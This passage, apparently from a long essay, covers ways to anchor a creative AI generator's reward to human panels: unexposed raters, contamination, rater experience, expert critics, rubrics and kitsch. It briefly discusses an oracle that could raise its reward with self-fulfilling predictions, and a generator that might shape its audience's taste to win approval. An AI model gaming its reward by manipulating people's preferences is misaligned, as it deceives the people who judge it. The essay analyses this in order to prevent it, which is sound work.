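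A streaming service could copy the method by choosing some listeners at random and keeping generated songs away from them. Each week it would play the same pair of new songs to a few of these listeners and to a sample of ordinary listeners, then compare their choices. Google's studies usually lasted about three months, and their curves suggest that a shorter test could understate the shift in taste. If the eventual shift was 12 points and half of what remained appeared each month, the service would find 6 points after one month and 10.5 after three.

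Sample size also matters. With 200 independent judgments in each group, a 12-point gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it would probably stand out from chance. A 3-point gap would need about sixteen times as many judgments to stand out as clearly.

Hohnhold and O'Brien expect the method to work outside advertising. But clicking on ads is a simpler habit than preferring one song to another, so taste may not change over time in the same way. A service also controls only what it plays itself, so if the listeners it has set aside hear generated songs elsewhere, the comparison will underestimate how much the generator has changed people's taste.

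### When exposed people join the panel

Some exposed people will probably get through the screening. If $c$ is the share of the panel who are in fact exposed, $p_U$ is how often unexposed raters favour a work and $p_E$ is how often exposed raters do, the panel as a whole will favour it at the rate

$$p_{\text{panel}} = (1-c)\,p_U + c\,p_E$$

If unexposed raters favour the work 50% of the time, exposed raters favour it 62% of the time, and 30% of the panel is exposed, the panel's overall rate is $0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 62 = 53.6\%$. The 3.6-point error is easy to miss because it is about the size of the standard error for a panel that makes 200 independent judgments. Random errors tend to cancel out over successive panels, but this one always favours the generator's style.

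The last column below shows the effect of feeding such a preference into the retraining loop from the earlier two-style example. Each style starts with half the output, and every new panel has the same share of exposed members.

| Exposed share of panel | Panel favours the generator's style | Apparent induced shift | That style's share of output after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 12.0 points | 50% |
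| 10% | 51.2% | 10.8 points | 62% |
| 30% | 53.6% | 8.4 points | 81% |
| 60% | 57.2% | 4.8 points | 95% |
| 90% | 60.8% | 1.2 points | 99% |

The third column is the apparent shift, which the developer would calculate by subtracting the panel's result from the 62% among people known to be exposed. It shrinks from 12 points to 1.2 as contamination rises, so a developer might conclude that the generator's influence was fading when it was spreading.

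If the developer knew $c$, they could rearrange the formula to recover the original 50%. But if they thought only 15% of the panel was exposed when the true figure was 30%, the correction would give 52.1% and remove less than half of the error.

Human imitators make $c$ especially hard to estimate. Yakura and colleagues' podcast study suggests that people may pick up a model's phrasing without using the model. If novelists start to write like a popular story generator, their readers will get used to its style through books written by people. Neither account records nor honest answers to a questionnaire will reveal this exposure.

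A rotating panel stays current because its members live in the present culture, but the generator can also influence them through that culture. The longer a generator has been popular, the harder it is to find people whose taste it hasn't influenced, even indirectly. Those who remain may avoid new books and music, or dislike anything that resembles AI. A panel of such people would be less exposed, but it might no longer represent the audience.

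### Experienced raters answer differently

Other panels show what happens when people answer similar questions more than once. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews about 60,000 households a month. Each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more. Each month's sample therefore contains eight groups, from households at their first interview to those at their eighth. Each group should represent the whole country, so all eight should have about the same unemployment rate.

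*The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that the measured US unemployment rate differs between people's first and last survey interviews. In the first half of 2014, the rate was 7.5% among people at their first interview and 6.1% among those at their last, while the official rate was 6.5%. The gap had grown from an average of 0.5 points in 1976–1980 to 1.0 in 2009–2013.

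The bias arises partly because some households refuse or can't be reached, so the groups no longer contain comparable people. Krueger and colleagues estimate that rising nonresponse explains up to 45% of a jump in the bias after the survey's redesign in 1994. But the bias also grew slightly among people who completed all eight interviews. After the redesign, people who had done several interviews became less likely to say they were looking for work, even when they had only just lost a job. Careful design can apparently avoid most of the bias, since Canada's survey also interviews people repeatedly and has none, and the UK's has only a little.

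A taste panel that retires people after two pairs of stories should mostly avoid this problem. But a developer who measures the induced shift by comparing new recruits with long-serving raters could mistake the effects of practice, or of who stays on the panel, for the generator's influence. A comparison group of raters who have judged the same number of stories, all written by people, would help separate these effects. The developer should also keep the instructions the same, since the labour survey's bias jumped when its questions changed.

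Practice affects psychology experiments too. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015), people completed the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The experimental effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially when people switched conditions, perhaps because seeing both versions of a task helped them work out what it was testing. Someone who has compared many AI stories with human ones might similarly start guessing which story the developer wants them to choose instead of choosing the one they like.

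Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, found that workers on the websites where researchers usually hire raters often take part in several related experiments. A story developer who recruits there may get people who rated another company's stories last week. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* relays advice to keep a record of what each person has already done. A developer could do this for its own raters, but would need other companies' records to know what else they had rated.

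### Keeping other people's opinions out

Hearing what other people like can also sway raters. Salganik and colleagues designed Music Lab to measure this effect. They chose 48 songs by bands that participants were unlikely to know, excluding any band that had toured widely or had many visitors to its web page. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a teenage website didn't recognise any of the bands.

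The site randomly assigned about a fifth of visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 independent listeners and 700 people in each world. The second time, they listed the songs in the eight worlds by popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent.

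Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among independent listeners, and the inequality grew when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did very badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Downloads on a live service are a poor substitute for a panel's judgment because they depend partly on which songs happened to get an early lead.

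Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners, but they note that this popularity also reflects listeners' existing preferences. Most of the participants were American teenagers and young adults, who had presumably grown up with the radio hits of the time. Music Lab kept the independent listeners from seeing one another's choices, but they still brought their existing tastes. The experiment shows why raters shouldn't see ratings or sales figures, but it didn't test whether hearing one song in a style makes people prefer the next.

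Independent listeners also gave few judgments each. In the first run, 1,441 of them listened to songs 5,394 times, or about 112 times per song. At least half of all participants heard no more than one song. An unexposed panel for music would probably need many people, even if each judged very little.

### Rewarding only works the public never sees

Music Lab used unknown songs so that nobody could have heard them before. A developer could go further and reward a generator only for works that are never released. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose something similar for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can increase its reward by making predictions that come true because people believe them. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

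Most of the time, people see the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, waits to find out what happens and scores the prediction automatically. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the oracle's prediction of some quantity $F$, and $S$ is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for predicting the average outcome. $I_E$ is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle does best by giving $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it expects $F$ to have if nobody reads the prediction.

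They tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict accurately what companies would make when nobody saw the prediction. It remained wrong about the profits that followed published predictions, because it received no reward for getting those right. An oracle rewarded for published predictions could have been exactly right about the same company by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

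A generator rewarded by its own audience could benefit from the same effect by releasing songs that lead listeners to like its next ones. In the counterfactual version, the generator would release most of its songs but be rewarded only for songs that were sent to the panel and never released. The analogy is imperfect, because a computer can check a company's profit without anyone reading the prediction, but somebody has to listen to a song to judge it.

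A developer who withholds the songs also has to screen raters for earlier exposure to the generator's work. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after hiding one oracle's answer, people mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. Similarly, withholding a song doesn't help if the rater has already heard a hundred released songs by the same generator.

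*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the AI system works out what would happen if nobody read its answer and plans as though that were the case, so no answers are ever hidden. For a creative generator, this calculation would replace the unexposed panel and would need a learned model of how people's preferences change.

### Whether unexposed raters judge better

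People who haven't seen a generator's work are less likely to have been influenced by it, but they may judge it less well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people to read articles and say whether a person or an AI had written them. Four readers who had never used language models, or hadn't used them for writing, identified 56.7% of the AI articles but labelled about half of the human ones as AI. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet they were fairly confident. Five readers who often used AI for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and labelled only about 4% of the human ones as AI. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

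Experience may not explain the whole difference, because Russell and colleagues were looking for the best detectors. They tested ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and often used AI, and kept only the four who did well. One of the poor detectors used AI every day, but not for writing. Most of the study concerned non-fiction, but in a pilot with Reddit stories, the same four inexperienced readers identified 62.5% of the AI stories, partly by noticing how informal the human ones were.

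Skill at detecting one model's writing may also not carry over to newer models. One of the five experienced readers identified 93.3% of the articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, but only 16.7% of those from the newer o1-pro. This reader had treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro wrote more informally.

Detecting AI text is different from judging its quality, and a reader who recognises a story as AI may mark it down for that reason alone. But some of what experienced readers notice does affect quality. One of them looked for recurring names, and 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude, another model, contained an Emily or a Sarah. Either name is fine in a single story, and the fault is noticeable only to someone who has read much of the model's output. A panel whose members each read four stories will tend to miss such repetition,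 so the generator will lose little reward for it, although regular readers may find it very tiresome.

Unexposed raters may also favour work simply because it feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They describe the score that raters give a text $y$, apart from random noise, as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + b \log p_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the text really is for its purpose and $p_0(y)$ is its probability under a base language model, one that has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained on preferences. If $b$ is positive, raters give higher scores to more predictable text of the same quality.

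To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and people had rated them equally correct. The more predictable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Their estimate of $b$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Training then magnifies the bias. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy under this reward raises each text's original probability to the power $1 + b/\lambda$, apart from the effect of true quality. When $b$ and $\lambda$ are equal, that power is 2, so if the model originally produced one coffee joke twice as often as another equally good one, it will now produce it four times as often. When $\lambda$ is a quarter of $b$, the power is 5 and the ratio rises to 32, so a strong preference for familiar text can make the model repeat one joke and almost never produce others that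 are just as good.

Zhang and colleagues used ratings of helpfulness, and $b$ may be different for fiction. But the bias probably doesn't depend on having seen a particular generator's work, so changing the raters won't remove it. It might change which writing feels familiar, though. Unexposed raters would mostly be familiar with the conventions of human writing, while a generator's regular readers might also be familiar with its habits. Rotation could keep the generator from being rewarded for its own familiar style, but the panel would still reward stories for being typical of human writing.

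Some of that preference is reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often just bad. Earlier researchers found that making a model choose its words more randomly did more to make the text incoherent than to make it seem new.

Newcomers may not have settled preferences about this kind of work. Most stories have both strengths and weaknesses, and according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters assessing such an answer may form a judgment on the spot from whichever quality they happen to notice. The paper recommends letting people say they are unsure without penalising them, which a story panel could easily do.

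Repeated contact can also make people like something more, and it isn't always clear whether their judgment has improved or worsened. The psychologist James Cutting studied this with Impressionist paintings in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003). The University of Leeds's *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that he briefly showed students some of the less well-known ones and found that they came to prefer the paintings they had seen more often.

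The Leeds researchers noticed that all of those paintings were good, so the students might have been learning to appreciate them. They repeated the experiment with 57 students and paintings by John Everett Millais and Thomas Kinkade, choosing Kinkade as an example of a bad painter. This time, seeing a painting more often didn't necessarily make people like it more. Repeated exposure may therefore help people tell good work from bad, which would make first impressions less reliable than later judgments.

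A gap between exposed and unexposed raters is hard to interpret. If 62% of exposed people favour a generator's story and 50% of unexposed people do, the exposed readers may have got used to its style, or they may have learned to see what is good about it. A gap in the other direction could mean that exposed readers had noticed faults that newcomers miss, or had tired of a good style.

A developer could deal with part of the problem by having some new recruits read twenty of the generator's stories before they judge any, and retiring them after they judge. These recruits could notice repetition across stories, such as a fourth character named Sarah. But the reading would also expose them to a little of the influence the panel is meant to exclude, so the developer would need to compare their choices with those of people who had just read twenty stories by human authors.

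## Using panels of expert critics

An expert panel uses people who read for a living, either critics or trained practitioners, to supply the reward. Someone who reads four of a generator's stories can't tell whether a twist is fresh or one the generator uses constantly. Experts have a better chance. They may well have seen the generator's work already, but everything else they know is supposed to keep them from mistaking a stock twist for a fresh one.

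Experts have read more stories to compare a new one with, so a hundred generated stories make up a smaller share of their reading. They often have to defend their verdicts to editors, students or other jurors, which means stating criteria that someone else can check against the text. Training may also teach them to distinguish prose that is easy to read from prose that is good, which would help against the bias toward familiar text that Zhang and colleagues found. These reasons are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them directly. A test would measure the preferences of critics and ordinary readers before and after months of reading stories from the same generator. The evidence so far mostly shows how experts' judgments differ from other people's at a single point in time.

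### Turning verdicts into a reward

A training run needs far more scores than critics could supply, so developers use substitutes, such as having an AI model score each work as an expert would. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.1 acts as an expert evaluator of short stories. It writes a detailed critique, then gives a score from 0 to 100, and is instructed to make even a difference of one or two points meaningful. No critic reads the story, so this anchors the reward to an AI model's approximation of expert taste.

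Another substitute is a reward model trained on experts' choices. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models that learned from edits, on the assumption that editors preferred the edited version. The models reached 74% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, and a study with nine professional writers supported their judgments. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used one of these models to score fiction by people and by AI. Passages where a language model had more uncertainty about what would come next tended to score slightly higher. The correlation was weak, about 0.1 for the AI text, but it ran in the opposite direction to the bias toward predictable text.

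The developer can also write the experts' criteria as a rubric and have an AI judge apply it. *POLARIS* (2026) does this for long stories, with criteria that include predictable plots and clichés. It argues that a trained reward model reduces quality to one number and can become outdated as the generator's output moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. A rubric's wording doesn't depend on that data. But the AI judge still has to decide what counts as a cliché, and an image that was fresh when someone wrote the rubric may be a cliché five years later.

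### What experts agree on

Psychologists have a standard method for using expert judges, the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) explain that researchers recruit people with experience in the field and ask them to rate a set of works against one another. The judges work alone and don't have to explain their ratings, which the researchers then average. Researchers must not give the judges a rubric, because an expert who follows a psychologist's criteria is no longer using expert judgment.

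Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether cheaper, nonexpert judges could replace experts. In the study, 205 students each wrote a tiny science-fiction poem in ten minutes, and ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity. A companion study did the same with short stories. The table shows agreement within each group as coefficient alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and rises both when judges agree more and when there are more of them.

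| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among 10 students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among all the students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |

With more than a hundred students, the average rating was very stable, but for poems it correlated only weakly with the poets' ratings. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities estimates what it would be if both groups were perfectly consistent. For poems, the result is still only about 0.25, so random error can't explain the disagreement, and the students collectively preferred different poems. A developer who replaces critics with a large enough crowd will get a precise measurement of the crowd's taste, which differs from the critics' taste.

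The correlation was much higher for stories, so the difference depends on the kind of work, and also on how experienced the novices are. Kaufman and Baer report that gifted high-school writers' ratings correlated with experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. For films, college students' ratings correlated with critics' at 0.43, while ratings on websites that attract enthusiasts correlated at 0.72. Keen amateurs might therefore be a reasonable compromise for some panels.

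Novices can also learn to imitate experts. In one small study that Kaufman and Baer describe, five people looked at sample drawings with experts' ratings, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings correlated at around 0.9 with those of five artists. Training novices this way might help where experts are scarce, though it would probably have to be repeated for each kind of work.

Experts don't always agree. When one researcher asked three composers to rate children's music, they disagreed so much that she couldn't use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another. Expertise can also be narrow, so someone who knows haiku well may be a poor judge of sonnets.

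Kaufman and Baer hold that experts should prevail when they disagree with novices about creativity, because a field's experts define what is creative in it. This makes expert judging valid more or less by definition, so a low correlation between expert and novice ratings isn't evidence that the experts judge better. They also ask how experts could be expected to recognise work that changes the rules their own standing depends on. An expert panel used to anchor rewards would have the same difficulty recognising such work.

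### Experts and general readers compare AI prose with human prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made the most detailed comparison on AI writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, they had 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the excerpt's intended content. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same material.

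This produced 150 pairs, each with one human excerpt and one AI excerpt. In another 90 pairs, the AI excerpt came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete works of the author it was imitating. They did this for 30 living authors.

The 28 writers then served as expert readers, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. No writer judged their own excerpts, and none of the readers knew which excerpts were AI-generated. Readers chose which of two excerpts was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer in style to a passage by the real author. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, making 10,920 judgments in total, 1,440 of them by experts.

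Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a number below 1 favours human writing and a number above 1 favours AI. These ratios can make a preference look stronger than it was. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which in a forced choice equals the square of the odds of choosing AI. The experts' odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means they chose the AI excerpt roughly 27% of the time. The percentages below for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in this way, and those for fine-tuning come from the paper.

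| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting only | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompting only | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, a reward based on the experts' judgments of quality would have favoured the human prose, while one based on general readers' judgments would have favoured the AI prose. The experts also agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did (κ = 0.41 versus 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

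The experts seem to have reacted to recognisable habits in AI writing. The more confidently a software detector classified a prompted excerpt as AI-written, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the detector's confidence. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship among the experts.

The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences.

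The expert readers weren't neutral, however. They had written all the human excerpts themselves, so they were comparing AI with people who had much the same training, and their preferences may partly reflect the kind of prose their programmes teach. Newspaper critics or romance editors might have judged differently. Newer models may also have fewer of the habits the experts disliked.

### When the gap between experts and readers closes

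Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines this using the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices. With prompting alone, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%, narrowing the gap to 6.7 points.

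This doesn't appear to be an independent replication. The 28 experts, the AI models and the experts' agreement scores match those in the earlier study, and only the group of 131 general readers is new. The studies also differ on whether any gap remains. Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed individual choices and found that the gap fell from about 31 points to 12 but was still statistically significant. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had only 90 majority verdicts per group, so they could easily have missed a gap of that size. Fine-tuning clearly narrowed the gap but may not have closed it.

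The simplest explanation for why the experts switched to preferring the fine-tuned prose is that they applied much the same standard and the prose met it. Their taste had no obvious reason to change, since they were reading different excerpts in the same blind test. Their agreement on quality also rose from 0.41 to 0.67, so they had not become confused. If the standard held, the panel did what a lasting anchor should do and preferred the better writing.

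But much of the disagreement between experts and the public came from faults that fine-tuning could remove, at a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning and generation. Without those faults, an expert panel would have given the generator a reward much closer to that of general readers. A developer who hired critics because they disagreed with the public in an early test shouldn't assume the disagreement will last. Critics might still differ from the public over whole novels, where plot, character and originality matter more, but 450-word imitations are too short to test this.

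The fine-tuned models were trained on authors' books, not on the experts' verdicts, so neither study shows what would happen to a generator trained to win the panel's approval. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that such a generator would eventually produce writing that the experts, or the reward model standing in for them, overrate. For example, critics who dislike explanation might overrate a story that explains nothing.

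### How many judges a panel needs

The difference in agreement affects how many people a developer must hire. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ raters from the reliability of one, $\rho_1$:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

Setting $\rho_n$ to 0.8, a common standard for good reliability, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{4(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}$$

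If κ is a rough stand-in for $\rho_1$, reaching 0.8 with experts, whose κ was 0.41, takes $4 \times 0.59 / 0.41 \approx 5.8$ raters, or six people. With general readers, whose κ was 0.08, it takes $4 \times 0.92 / 0.08 = 46$. For the fine-tuned excerpts, where κ was 0.67 and 0.12, it takes only two experts or 30 general readers. These are only estimates, because κ isn't quite the quantity the formula was designed for. The poetry ratings give similar results, with about eight poets or 30 students needed.

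Experts aren't necessarily more expensive than general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons, so six experts would cost $45 per pair. They paid general readers about $15 an hour. Forty-six general readers would cost less only if each spent under four minutes on a pair. Reading two 450-word excerpts takes about that long, and readers would need more time to write down a reason.

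The supply of experts is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 pairs to become useful. Collecting six judgments on each pair would take 12,000 judgments and cost $90,000. The 28 writers made about 50 judgments each, so at that rate the developer would need 240 writers.

### How much a rubric leaves out

The developer could save most of that money by asking a few experts for their criteria and letting an AI judge apply them. This works only if people can put what they value into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much they can. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, combines 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgments from seven fields, including fiction, humour, mathematics and journalism. The judgments come from real decisions and not from paid comparisons,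 and they are of three kinds:

- Gatekeepers accept or reject each submission, as when a publisher buys a book or a moderator removes a post.
- Expert curators pick a few winners from a large pool, as magazine editors and prize juries do.
- Communities vote, as when Reddit users upvote a story.

For each task, Spangher and colleagues used software to find criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, that predicted people's choices. An AI judge or a small program then scored every text on each criterion, and a model predicted the choices from those scores. A second model could also read the texts and learn directly from the choices. If the second model predicts better, it has learned something that the criteria don't contain.

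They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

The other 43% was lost when the preference became a list of criteria. Best-of lists of stories chosen by experts lost nothing measurable. On average across the seven fields, curators' choices were also the easiest to put into words, followed by gatekeepers' decisions and then votes. The differences were small in academic publishing, where the figures were 64% for paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The loss also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. Perhaps this is because a crowd's preferences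 come from many habits that nobody has had to explain, rather than from a standard that a few editors share and one of them could explain.

A rubric therefore seems to suit an expert panel better than a popular vote. But these percentages cover only the part of a preference that the full model could predict. If an editor's taste depends on something neither model detected, the rubric would miss it and the comparison would show no loss. The criteria also came from software and existing guides, so a rubric that a good editor wrote for the purpose might capture more.

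Using written criteria can also change which stories are chosen. Spangher and colleagues generated 18 stories for each of a set of prompts, added human-written ones, and ranked them all with both the full model and the criteria-based model. On average, the full model's top story placed at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, and the criteria-based model's top story placed at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. The criteria favoured rising action, payoffs and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

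Neither model was used to train a generator. If the pattern holds in training, a generator rewarded by a rubric would gradually lose some of the qualities that readers like but can't easily explain. A developer who has enough expert choices would probably do better to train the reward model on them directly and use the rubric to check what it has learned.

### Kitsch that readers enjoy

One reason to use critics is the suspicion that public approval leads generators to produce kitsch. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce it because of how developers train them. The paper's account of kitsch comes mainly from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. In his account, kitsch shows a subject, such as children running on grass, that reliably triggers a ready-made emotion. Its style is competent and conventional, which makes the subject easy to recognise,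 and it adds nothing to what people already feel about that subject.

Training a model to predict the next word makes common phrases and emotions more likely, which explains the conventional style. Training on human preferences then rewards whatever many people like. Klinge and colleagues add that language models have no inner life and therefore no artistic intention.

They tested part of this with ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and ten by GPT-4o on the same themes. Each of 101 readers first picked a definition of kitsch, then said which story in a pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The AI story got 59.5% of the votes for kitschier. That share was 85.1% among readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content and 31.8% among those who defined it simply as bad art. Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of votes, and some seem to have liked it for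 the qualities that made it kitsch. Readers who defined kitsch as easy, accessible writing had an 80% chance of preferring the AI story when they found it kitschier, and a 52% chance when they didn't.

This supports the claim that one older model's stories were sentimental and easy to like. It can't test the claim about artistic intention, which depends on what one thinks a mind needs to mean something. Klinge and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a training method that would solve the problem, but the fine-tuning studies are evidence against this, at least for style. Training on one author's books removed many of the clichés, and the experts then preferred the model's writing to human imitations.

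Many readers in this test could identify the more sentimental story, even though they weren't critics. A developer who wants less sentimentality could therefore ask ordinary readers how sentimental a story is and subtract that from the reward. But the readers enjoyed the sentimental stories, so the developer would be overruling their preferences.

### Whether critics should decide

The classic defence of giving some people's taste more weight is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond, but argued that some people are better judges of it. A good critic has sound sense and fine perception, has practised judging art, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. Hume's standard of taste is the shared verdict of such critics.

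Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. An expert's complaint that a story is full of stock phrases can similarly be checked by counting the phrases.

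Finding the key doesn't prove that a trace of iron spoils the wine, though. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that educated taste was better taste. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of more than 1,200 people in France to show that tastes in music, art and food followed class and education. Manual workers tended to choose *The Blue Danube*, while university teachers and artists tended to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. He argued that people acquire such tastes at home and at school, then treat them as a natural gift that sets them above others. On his account, a critic who calls a story kitsch is also claiming a social position. If he is right, an expert panel would reward a generator for suiting one class and present the result as quality.

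Some details of the writing studies fit Bourdieu's account. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their experts as an emerging literary elite, and one writer remarked that many American novelists come from fairly privileged backgrounds. Two experts independently marked down the same excerpt for explaining too much, a fault their training would teach them to notice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's history of creative-writing programmes, in which "find your voice" replaced "show, don't tell", the slogan of the 1940s and 1950s. One writer compared the programmes' tendency to make everyone write alike with the sameness of AI prose.

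But people whose taste comes from a privileged education can still notice something real. People who read music mostly learned at home or in paid lessons, and they hear things in a fugue that others miss. Hume also left room for differences that no critic can settle. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being wrong at any age. The objection is strongest when a panel goes beyond noticing a feature and decides that everyone should have less of it.

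One answer is a mixed jury of experts and general readers, but the developer must still decide how much each group counts. On the prompted excerpts, experts chose the AI prose about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If experts hold a quarter of the weight, the combined figure is 49.5%, almost an even split. The jury favours the AI prose if the experts' share is below roughly that level and the human prose if it is above, so the developer would in effect choose the winner by setting the weights.

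Separate scores avoid this. Many classical music competitions award one prize chosen by a jury and another chosen by the audience. Borowiecki, Asmat and Law compared the two in 370 competitions held between 1979 and 2021 and found that they went to the same musician only 38% of the time. Women and musicians from the host country were less likely to be the jury's top choice, but neither group was more or less likely to win the audience prize. Winning the audience prize predicted later competition wins, while coming first with the jury didn't. These results give little support for letting the jury alone decide.

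A developer could likewise train one version of a generator on critics' judgments and another on general readers', and let users choose. The version for general readers would still need its own anchor, such as a panel of unexposed raters, or the feedback loop would return. Critics' judgments might also need more than one score. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that experts often disagree substantially about AI-generated work, and treats this disagreement as part of judging creative work rather than as error. If a panel averages the scores of a critic who admires spare prose and one who admires ornate prose, it may reward stories that neither likes much.

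### Verdicts that depend on the running order

Expert juries can also be swayed by things that have nothing to do with the work. The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the most prestigious in classical music, draws lots to decide when each musician plays, so the order can't depend on how good a pianist is. Ginsburgh and Van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, found that the order of appearance was related to the results over eleven competitions. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) also found strong evidence of bias in the contest's piano and violin rankings between 1956 and 1999.

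In national finals for the Eurovision Song Contest, factors unrelated to quality affected the public's votes more than those of expert juries, so replacing experts with a popular vote wouldn't solve the problem of bias. Developers can deal with order effects more easily than the organizers of a live music competition can, by showing each judge the works in a different random order, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. A shared bias toward a familiar kind of prose is harder to remove, because changing the order of the stories doesn't affect it.

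### Critics are exposed too

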